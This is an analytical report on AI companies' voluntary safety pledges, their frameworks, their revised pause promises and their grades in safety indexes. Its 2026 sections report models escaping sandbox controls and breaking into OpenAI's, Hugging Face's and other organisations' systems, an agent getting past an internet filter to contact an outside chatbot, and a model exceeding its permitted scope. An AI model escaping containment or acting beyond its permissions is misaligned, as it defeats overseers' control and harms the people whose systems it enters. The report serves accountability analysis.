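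The two accounts conflict on OpenAI's bounty program. Stein-Perlman said that it excluded problems with OpenAI's models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks on bounties, saying it had expanded the program to include model issues. The company document they cite dates from 2023, so a rule change between July and December 2024 probably doesn't explain the conflict. Either Stein-Perlman missed something or Wang and colleagues read the document generously.

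Transformer also repeats a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o, released in 2024, through in one week. A whistleblower told the newspaper that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. This could not affect OpenAI's full marks for red-teaming, because the study leaves out press reports and scored the company on a different model, o1. Even if the report had concerned o1, a yes-or-no indicator would hardly have captured the rush, because it would count hurried tests too.

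The study also did not examine whether publishing the scores made any company behave differently. The nearest evidence it cites is research by Kogen (2024) on an older index, which ranks technology and telecommunications companies on how they respect users' rights. Kogen interviewed people at 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, among others, and found that the index gave social movements clear and newsworthy information. This suggests that campaigners can use a scorecard, but it does not show that companies respond to it.

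### Recommendations and the change of administration

Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges state what evidence would show that a company had kept them, and that each pledge fit the company's business. The second recommendation follows from cases like Palantir's. A separate set of White House commitments from 2024, on sexual images made without consent, already gives Meta and Microsoft different duties. The researchers also want companies to publish proof that they kept their pledges, for example in a report six months after signing. They praise Anthropic for a web page that matches each of its commitments to what it has done, although they don't treat the page as proof that Anthropic kept them. They found other companies' claims less persuasive. Meta, for example, counted publishing information about its models as sharing information with other companies and governments, but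 the researchers gave points only for sharing information that wasn't already public.

A report after six months would help with verification but would not supply the missing baseline. For that, each company would also have to describe its practices on the day it signed.

No later study appears to have scored the same companies on the same 30 questions. The peer-reviewed version, published in 2025, kept the cut-off of 31 December 2024, so the scores describe the companies and their models as they were almost two years ago. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index covers several of the same companies, but it uses different questions and letter grades, so it can't show whether these percentages have risen or fallen.

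The commitments outlasted the change of administration, at least in name. *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) describes them as "an important bridge to government action". But the officials who had said they would keep reminding companies of their responsibilities left office without setting up a monitoring system. Some of the points also depended on the government. All 16 companies earned one by joining a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, and OpenAI and Anthropic earned another by agreeing to give the institute access to their models. A change in federal policy could end such arrangements even if every company kept its commitments.

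The commitments were also meant to last only until regulations on the same issues took effect. It is unclear whether a law passed outside the United States, such as the EU's AI Act, would release the companies from them.

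## The 2024 Seoul commitments: who published a safety framework, and what it promised

The 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024 agreed to a list of good practices that closely matches the eight White House promises. The main addition was a safety framework, due before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

Under the commitments that the UK government announced with South Korea, each company should set risk thresholds, explain how it chose them, give examples of situations it would find intolerable, and seek input from trusted outsiders, including its home government where appropriate. It should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

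But the text also gives companies a lot of discretion. Each company decides whether the remaining risk is low enough to continue. It can withhold sensitive commercial information if disclosure would harm the company far more than it would benefit the public. It can change its approach later, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. The commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company well behind the leaders could argue that it has promised very little.

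In the UK government's press release for the signing, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI said he expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. The public could do this only if the companies published something to assess.

### Twelve frameworks from 20 signatories

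METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, keeps a public list of the frameworks, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The late-2025 version lists 12 published frameworks and six companies that had signed the commitments but not published a framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the 12 documents, reports that four more companies had joined the original 16 signatories.

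| Status by late 2025 | Original 16 | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Finished framework, probably by the Paris deadline or soon after | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI | Magic |
| Finished framework later in 2025 | xAI | Nvidia |
| Some other document | IBM, Samsung | |
| No framework | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |

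The first row is partly inferred. An earlier version of METR's list, from between February and August 2025, already included those ten companies' frameworks and a draft from xAI. A second check is the Seoul Commitment Tracker, in which an AI watchdog nonprofit graded the original 16 signatories. The nonprofit, The Midas Project (2025), announced on 19 February that six of them had received an F. That matches the number of original signatories that METR still does not credit with a framework, if IBM and Samsung count among them.

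Published counts also differ because of IBM and Samsung. IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. In March 2025 METR (2025) described these as "similar documents" but listed them separately from the 12 frameworks. Including them means that 14 of 20 signatories published, or 12 of the original 16, while excluding them lowers the counts to 12 of 20 and 10 of 16. The stricter count is better for judging the Seoul promise, at least in IBM's case, because METR notes that IBM's summary is not a framework for managing severe risks.

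Some signatories had little time to publish a framework because the British government added them to the list on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline. MLex (2025) reported that the additions included more Chinese companies. The short notice may excuse MiniMax for missing the deadline, but hardly for still having no framework at the end of the year.

The two versions of METR's list also offer a rough test of whether publicly naming companies without a safety framework gets them to publish one. In the earlier version, eight signatories had no finished framework. That count includes xAI, which had a draft, but excludes IBM and Samsung. By late 2025, only two of the eight, xAI and Nvidia, had published finished frameworks, and they may have had other reasons for doing so. The test is weak because METR presents the list neutrally and few customers are likely to read it.

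### What the published frameworks contain

A company can publish a framework without promising much in it. METR recorded whether each of the 12 frameworks contains capability thresholds, conditions for halting a model's release, and conditions for halting its development. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same companies' frameworks for SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk.

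| Company | SaferAI score | Thresholds | Halts release | Halts development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 33% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | 24% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 21% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | 18% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | 18% | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | 16% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | 16% | No | No | Yes |
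| Magic | 11% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Naver | 10% | No | Yes | No |
| Cohere | 8% | No | No | No |

Only six of the 12 frameworks contain all three elements, so by late 2025 just six of the 20 signatories had published the central parts of what they promised. (Anthropic has since dropped its commitment to pause.) Cohere's framework appears on a list of published frameworks just as Anthropic's does, but it has none of the three elements. It covers harms such as malware and discriminatory outputs, and Cohere explicitly left out nuclear risks and self-replicating models because it considered the research on them immature.

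Graders disagree about how much a company must do to meet the commitment. The Midas Project judged that ten of the 16 original signatories, including Meta, had failed to fulfil every part of it. METR later found all three central elements in Meta's framework. Anthropic received the highest grade in the Midas Project's tracker, a B-, and the group criticised every company's risk thresholds as vague and incomplete.

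Stelling and colleagues looked at the wording in much more detail. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: finding risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them. One or two researchers made the first judgements and two others reviewed them. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The median company scored 18%.

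The median score of 18% doesn't measure how much of its Seoul promise a company kept, because the criteria go well beyond the Seoul text. The researchers describe them as an aspirational benchmark. They scored only what the frameworks contain, not what the companies do. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third, although the researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score.

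Low scores matter here mainly because vague promises are hard to break. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words like "severe" without saying how they would measure severity. Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without anyone breaking a promise. Companies also revise their frameworks. METR lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, and Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification, although companies are supposed to give public reasons under the Seoul commitments.

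### How much companies could learn from each other

The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of the 12 on every criterion. Suppose one company scores 80% on audits and 10% on thresholds, while another scores 20% and 60%. Their averages are 45% and 40%, but a company that matched the first on audits and the second on thresholds would average 70%. Across all 65 actual criteria, a company that matched the best score on each would get 54%.

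| Group of criteria | Median company | Best practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% |

The median company could triple its score, and even Anthropic could gain 20 points, by adopting promises that other companies have already made in writing. This weakens the excuse that stronger promises are impractical. A scorecard could also help a company that wants to improve by showing which rival's text to copy.

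Companies could learn the most from one another in governance, though lack of knowledge is probably not the main obstacle there. Anthropic was the only company to describe in detail a role similar to an executive in charge of risk, and the median score on that criterion was zero. Appointing such a person takes no scientific breakthrough, but the company must be willing to let someone slow down a launch. In risk analysis, copying other companies' best practices would bring a company's score only to 39%, because no company has described good methods for much of it.

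The 54% figure is probably somewhat too high. Taking the best of 12 scores on every criterion tends to pick out cases where the scorers were generous. The calculation also assumes that a small company could adopt everything that suits a large one, and that all the practices fit together. Companies could already read each other's frameworks in 2025, so the remaining gap suggests that seeing a better practice is often not enough to make a company adopt it. SaferAI can't yet show whether its scores change this, because its first ratings, in 2024, covered all of a company's public documents and not just its framework, so the two rounds aren't comparable.

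### xAI's late framework

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, responded to the Paris deadline with a draft. 512 Pixels' *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy* quotes a TechCrunch report that it was eight pages long. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a 2026 review of the Midas Project's findings, describes it as largely placeholders. On 19 February the Midas Project publicly named xAI among the companies that had fallen short.

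xAI had set itself a deadline of 10 May for the final version and missed it. The Midas Project pointed this out, and the press picked it up, including Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. In July xAI drew more criticism, which Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, covered. The final framework of xAI (2025) has the date 20 August, more than six months after the Seoul deadline and more than three months after the company's own.

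The complaints came first, but this is weak evidence that they caused the publication. xAI had already promised a final version before anyone complained that it was late, and it then took another three months to publish one. New rules were also coming. The EU published its Code of Practice, which calls for signatories to have a safety framework, in July 2025, and California's governor signed a law requiring frameworks that September. In its next version, dated 30 December, xAI (2025) stated that the framework complied with the California law, which took effect two days later. xAI (2026) has since issued another version, effective 30 June 2026. Embarrassment may have kept xAI from dropping the missing framework, but the law is at least as good an explanation for the later versions.

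Publication also did little to restrain xAI at first. Under its August framework, xAI was not to release a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. According to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later, though it lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model may be a greater danger when it acts on a user's behalf, as coding models often do. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time, just under the limit.

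The finished framework that critics had demanded from xAI was weaker than the draft on at least one severe risk. Stelling and colleagues report that the draft contained specific capability thresholds, that the final version removed these thresholds, and that Grok 4, released between the two versions, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. This is compatible with Gallagher's account of a thin draft and a fuller final version, because xAI could add a limit on lying while removing the limits on hacking.

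### Google and the missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google had a safety framework, but on 9 April Fortune (2025) argued that the company had broken its promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. In August, the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians made a similar accusation. This timeline draws on TIME and Nolan (2025), *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*.

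| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, and soon offers it to all free users |
| 3 April | A Google manager tells TechCrunch that the release is experimental and a report will follow at the full launch |
| 9 April | Fortune reports an apparent breach of Google's promises |
| 16 April | Google publishes a short model card, with only a brief section on safety tests |
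| 28 April | Google adds a 17-page document with detailed results, but doesn't name its outside testers |
| Late June | Google publishes a longer report |
| 29 August | PauseAI publishes the parliamentarians' letter |

The letter can't have prompted the documents, since Google had already published all of them, but the criticism in April might have. Google had said that the model card would come with the full launch, but published it a week after Fortune's article, while the model was still officially a preview. Critics may therefore have led Google to publish the card earlier. But Google had already run safety tests and promised to publish the results, so it would probably have released something anyway. Google's first card and OpenAI's report on its Deep Research tool earlier that year both appeared 22 days after release, so a delay of about three weeks may simply have been typical of safety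 reports for rushed launches.

There is better evidence that pressure produced a smaller disclosure. Google had not answered an earlier press question about whether it had shared the model with governments. When TIME was preparing to report on the letter, Google said it had given the model to the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, and to outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It also said the institute received the model only after the public release. The late timing was unflattering, and Google had little obvious reason to reveal it unprompted.

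In their letter, the parliamentarians asked Google to go further by treating any public release as deployment, publishing safety reports on a fixed timetable, and naming its testers and the dates of their tests for every release. In its statements to TIME and Fortune, Google did not accept any of these requests as a rule for future models. It maintained that it was fulfilling its Seoul commitments.

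Google can argue that it met the literal terms of the Seoul commitments. Companies agreed to report publicly on what their models can do, but the text sets no deadline for each model. They also agreed to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in risk assessment, which does not clearly require naming them. But such a report is meant to let others see the risks of a model that people are using, and hundreds of millions of people had access to this one before Google published any test results.

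Campaigners criticised other companies less for similar conduct. OpenAI published no safety report on GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model, and Meta's model card for Llama 4 had about as little detail as Google's first one. PauseAI's British director told TIME that the group had chosen Google because it was nearby, as DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Campaigners with few staff have to choose their targets, so a company's chance of facing this kind of pressure may depend as much on its location as on its conduct.

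### The parallel Chinese commitments

The organisers of the Seoul commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), but only Zhipu signed there. Its chief executive spoke then of the "crucial responsibility of ensuring AI safety". MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. All three are among the six signatories without a published framework, though Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had told the Future of Life Institute by December 2025 that it was developing a plan for existential risks.

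Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of China's leading developers, never joined the Seoul commitments, but they did sign a domestic pledge. In December 2024 the state-backed China AI Industry Alliance announced safety commitments by 17 companies. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, name Alibaba, DeepSeek, Baidu and ByteDance among them, and AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) adds Huawei and Tencent. The companies promised to assess models before release, keep testing them afterwards, set up safety teams and be more transparent.

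AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes these promises as closely mirroring the Seoul ones. Both cover testing and transparency, but AGORA's summary of the Chinese text includes nothing like Seoul's central demand, that companies publish a framework with thresholds above which they would hold back a model. A July 2025 update to the Chinese text asked signatories to do more to assess how people might misuse AI in high-risk settings, and another five companies signed it.

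So Alibaba and DeepSeek have made some promises, and they may also test their models. Zhang and colleagues cite a report that DeepSeek has tested its models for self-replication and hacking abilities, though DeepSeek did not publish the results. The nearest Chinese equivalent to a full framework is a template for developers to adopt, published in July 2025 by the nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise. It sets "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings and "red lines" that can trigger limits on further development or release.

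Neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek appears to have published a framework of its own. Stelling and colleagues found none, and the Future of Life Institute gave both companies an F for safety frameworks in December 2025. Neither company was among the five with fuller frameworks in the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*.

The Midas Project's tracker can't have drawn Chinese companies into either pledge, because its first grades appeared after the 17 companies had signed the Chinese pledge and the British government had added the new names to the Seoul list. The two pledges' similar wording suggests that the Seoul text had some influence in China, through a state-backed industry body that adapted it. Zhang and colleagues now recommend that Chinese regulators make frameworks mandatory for frontier developers.

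## Promises to pause development: how they were weakened, and the pauses of 2026

The strongest promise in the Seoul commitments is to stop. In the text the UK government published, companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds. The clause makes no exception for a company whose rivals continue development or deployment, but when a company would have to stop depends largely on its own safety framework.

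### Anthropic's policy before and after February 2026

Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. In the original version, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, required the company to show that each notably stronger model was well below certain danger thresholds, such as the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. Otherwise, Anthropic would treat the model as having crossed the threshold and apply stricter safeguards. If those weren't ready, it would use temporary measures that gave the same protection, such as blocking some of the model's answers. If that failed, it would withdraw the model or, where the danger was theft, delete the weights. It would also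 pause training on any model at least as capable until its security was good enough. Anthropic expected to need the harshest steps only rarely.

A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The promise to pause was therefore never unconditional, although someone who read only the policy's opening lines would have thought it was.

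Rivals' conduct is central to version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic lists the safeguards it thinks the whole industry needs, but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its remaining promises to delay are in an appendix and concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines for now as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one.

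| Situation | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads | Apply the required safeguards or stop | Delay until the risk is contained or the lead is gone |
| Rivals are close, and all have strong safeguards | Apply the required safeguards or stop | Delay until Anthropic's safeguards match theirs |
| Rivals are close, and at least one is careless | Apply the required safeguards or stop, but Anthropic may lower the requirements | No promise to delay |
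| Anthropic can't tell how careful its rivals are | Apply the required safeguards or stop | Anthropic uses its judgement |

Uncertainty now works in Anthropic's favour. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to apply stricter safeguards when it was unsure about a model's abilities. The new promises apply only when it has "clear" or "strong" evidence about its competitors, and it concedes that it will often lack enough information to tell.

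Version 3.0 restrains Anthropic less than its predecessor did, but it requires more explanation. The company must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If it goes ahead with a dangerous model largely because rivals' models are dangerous too, it must explain this publicly and get approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company.

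Readers asked whether Anthropic could still pause in other situations, and in April 2026 the company clarified that it could. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July, adds that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" even where the appendix does not require it. Outsiders could hardly ever show that Anthropic had broken this statement of intent.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

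OpenAI kept a written duty to halt development when it replaced its first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), with the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The new framework defines "High" and "Critical" levels of dangerous ability in biology and chemistry, hacking, and improving AI itself. A model is Critical in hacking if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. When a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards.

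This duty has two weak points. OpenAI can end the halt by deciding what safeguards a Critical model needs, although it must then apply them. OpenAI's leaders can also reject the safeguards its internal safety group recommends, though a board committee oversees their decisions.

The rewrite also added a clause on competitors. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause as soon as it appeared. As written, the clause is narrower than Anthropic's new policy because OpenAI can use it only after a rival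 has released such a system, while a close rival can be enough to end Anthropic's duty to delay even if that rival has released nothing.

AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged the new text clearly better than the old one, partly because it covers the danger that a model used inside the company might act against its developers' wishes. But it also found that OpenAI hadn't committed to much, because the company didn't specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

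In February 2026, safety experts and OpenAI disagreed over what the company's safety framework required. According to Fortune (2026), the experts claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with High hacking ability, without the required safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods. The framework's wording supports both readings. Its description of the risk mentions long-range autonomy, but its list of safeguards does not, and calls for protection against misalignment in any large-scale internal use.

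There is less evidence on Google DeepMind and Meta. Both had conditions for halting in their 2025 frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute lists them among the companies that have since weakened or dropped their pause pledges. The institute recommends that Google DeepMind "reverse the backsliding" and reports that it is unclear who at the company could halt a release without top executives' approval. It makes no similar recommendation to Meta, which may mean that Meta's change matters less or that the reviewers had more pressing complaints about the company.

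### Does a lone pause make things worse?

Anthropic defends the change by arguing that the danger to society comes from all developers together. It says that if careful companies stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the companies that stopped will lose their ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic (2026) adds that its tests often can't show whether a model has crossed a threshold, that governments have been slow to act, and that no company could meet some of the highest security standards alone. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that meeting the strictest of these standards was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

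Suppose, for illustration, that three developers each have a 2% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, for a total of roughly 6%. If one pauses and the other two become no more dangerous, the total falls to about 4%. The pause increases the total risk only if each rival's risk rises above 3%, an increase of more than half. With ten such developers, an increase of about 11% in each rival's risk, from 2% to 2.2%, would cancel the benefit. If the company that pauses was safer than the others, its pause removes less risk, so a smaller increase would cancel the benefit.

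Anthropic's argument is therefore strongest when a careful company has many close rivals and would have to pause for a long time. It is weak for a pause of a few weeks, which is too short for a company to lose much influence or research. It is also weak when the danger comes mainly from the company's own model, such as one that might break out during training, because stopping removes that danger whatever rivals do. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals kept developing AI, had not yet arisen.

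Keeping the new promise can still cost a company money. A company with a six-month lead that delays for four months gives up four months in which it could have sold a product nobody else had, and matching a rival's safeguards also costs money. Critics would therefore go slightly too far if they said that a promise that lapses under competition binds a company only when keeping it costs nothing. But the new policy stops binding when the lead is gone and at least one rival is careless, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

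A conditional promise can still be useful, as it was in the race model by Han and colleagues, if companies can check on one another. Anthropic's promise to match its rivals depends on strong evidence that all of them are being careful. A trustworthy outside evaluator could make the promise binding by supplying that evidence. But if the evaluator found that one serious competitor was careless, Anthropic would no longer be bound.

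The companies' more recent calls for restraint are also conditional. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic and OpenAI, within days of each other, endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. All three would require several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on verifiable terms. None offered to pause first or defined what would start or end a pause.

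### Is an open revision a breach?

Anthropic followed its own procedure by publishing the new version, and it gave its reasons. The Seoul commitments also allow companies to change their approach if they do this. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports a further justification. The old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could mean very costly safeguards or even a pause. This is a real problem, although the old policy limited it by requiring Anthropic to prove that a model was below the threshold, with Anthropic itself judging the proof.

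Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments. But he accepts that people could easily have thought Anthropic had committed to pause even if no other company did, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. A reader commenting on the piece argued that the old text clearly read as unconditional, so making the policy conditional was a massive change.

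The timing somewhat supports the critics. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the new policy took effect, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds, the ability to fully do the job of an entry-level AI researcher, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Crossing the threshold would not automatically have forced a pause, because Anthropic already had the required security, though it would also have had to make a written case that it had reduced the risk of misalignment to an acceptable level. The next threshold would have required protection against theft by hostile states. Anthropic gave up the promise before it became hard to keep. That was more honest than breaking it later, but it also meant that nobody saw whether Anthropic would have kept it.

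The revision seems to be both an honest correction and a retreat from what Anthropic promised in Seoul. Version 3.0 allows for cases in which Anthropic goes ahead even though the risk from systems like its own is high across the industry. If Anthropic did this with a model whose risks it couldn't keep below its thresholds, it would break the Seoul clause, unless it had defined those thresholds relative to its rivals. Changing the policy removed Anthropic's written plan for keeping the clause, but did not in itself break it.

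### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, five months after Anthropic rewrote its policy, an emergency tested the companies' restraint. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how several models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An unreleased internal research model was mainly responsible.

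On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training. It had stopped reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and reward, for two weeks and put its largest frontier training run on hold, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI also admitted that it had not been monitoring the model that escaped. It now requires closer monitoring of its most capable training runs, which takes about 20% more computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's new urgency to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical level in hacking.

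If OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical, its framework would have required it to halt development until it had specified the safeguards. But in August it had only preliminary evidence, so the pause went somewhat beyond the written rule. The break-in did not trigger that rule, which concerns a model's abilities rather than its actions. Even so, Fortune reported that safety experts thought OpenAI might already have crossed its own red lines, because the models had reportedly worked independently for days. That would seem to meet the condition OpenAI had relied on in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

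The halt was short. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and classified Astra as Critical on 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Two days later, AFP reported, it began releasing the model to selected customers. OpenAI did restrict the public version, which refuses advanced hacking requests. But the episode shows that a duty to halt until safeguards exist can delay a model by weeks without preventing its release. OpenAI is also rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so the next pause may fall under different rules.

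A second pause followed in September. Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, got past an internet filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could use tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. It does not appear to have announced a restart by early October.

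On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably keep to what it was permitted to do. The framework's rule on halting did not clearly require either decision, since neither was based on a new finding that a model had become Critical. Shelving the model was probably the bigger sacrifice, because OpenAI gave up a planned product while its rivals kept releasing theirs.

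Anthropic also announced, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills and had paused its higher-risk training environments (simulated tasks on which models practise) for several weeks. A month earlier, Anadolu Agency reported, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, which probably prompted the pause. The promises in the appendix to its policy don't seem to have required the pause, because they depend on competitors and concern models more capable than any Anthropic is known to have declared. In September, according to Reuters, Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident. It has not updated its policy since July, so the pause has not led it to restore a firmer promise.

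### Incidents compared with pledges and grades

Incidents seem to have influenced these companies more than pledges or grades did. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute criticised the weakened pledges and asked Anthropic to reverse its change, but Anthropic has not. Within weeks of the break-ins, both Anthropic and OpenAI stopped work that their written rules did not clearly require them to stop. Neither is known to have waited for its rivals to do the same, which suggests that a leading company, at least, can manage a short pause on its own.

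But the comparison is not entirely fair to pledges. An incident brings angry victims, possible lawsuits, political attention and direct evidence that something is wrong, while a low grade brings much less. OpenAI's written rules also helped in August. The company had defined a Critical level of hacking ability 16 months earlier, so its staff could test Astra against a fixed standard, with a stated consequence if the model met it. Without that definition, they might have argued about whether the model was dangerous at all. Anthropic likewise credits its old policy with pushing it to develop better filters against biological weapons, which it began using in May 2025, before any disaster forced it to.

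Relying on incidents to trigger pauses would also defeat the purpose of promising to pause. The July break-in did limited damage, and OpenAI could investigate it and change its methods. But companies wrote their thresholds for dangers such as engineered pandemics, where the first incident might kill millions of people and a pause afterwards would come too late.

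## The AI Safety Index: grades, and which companies answer its survey

In the Summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute criticised the weakened pause promises. This was the fourth edition, after those of late 2024, July 2025 and December 2025 (which the institute calls Winter 2025). The institute grades companies and also invites them to answer a survey. The survey is voluntary, so the list of companies that answer it provides a record of participation in addition to the grades.

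### How reviewers reach a grade

The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June 2026, mostly from the companies' own documents, and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | What it covers | Best grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests of current models for dangerous abilities | C+ (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind) |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents, military use | B- (Anthropic) |
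| Safety frameworks | 4 | Published rules for severe risks | B- (Anthropic) |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling far more capable systems | D+ (Anthropic, OpenAI) |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Company structure and protection for whistleblowers | B (Anthropic) |
| Information sharing | 10 | Openness about models and incidents, voluntary pledges, positions on regulation | B+ (Anthropic) |

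Seven reviewers then graded the domains they knew best, using a written scale. For safety frameworks, a C means a basic framework without clear thresholds, and an F means no credible framework. Reviewers decide for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages their grades within each domain and then averages the six domain grades, so a domain with four indicators counts as much as one with ten.

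| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score | Current harms | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C | B- |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | C- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | C- | D |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | D- | D- |
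| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F | D- |

An A is worth 4.0, a C 2.0 and an F zero. The Future of Life Institute seems to round down, because OpenAI's 2.28 counts as a C and a C+ starts at 2.3, though the report's text once gives OpenAI a C+. OpenAI therefore fell 0.02 short of keeping its earlier C+, and xAI fell 0.05 short of a D-. With margins this small, the scores are a better guide than the letters. The widest gap between companies next to each other in the ranking is 0.69, between Google DeepMind and Meta.

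Even the leading companies did badly on existential safety. The reviewers found that none had a credible plan for controlling the systems it is trying to build. None of the nine companies had run trials to measure how much its flagship model helps people cause real-world harm.

### Participation in the survey

In April 2026 the institute emailed the companies 35 questions. Almost half are about whistleblowing, meaning how staff can report dangers or broken promises. The rest cover outside testing, the company's own use of its models, and its safety teams. The institute publishes the answers.

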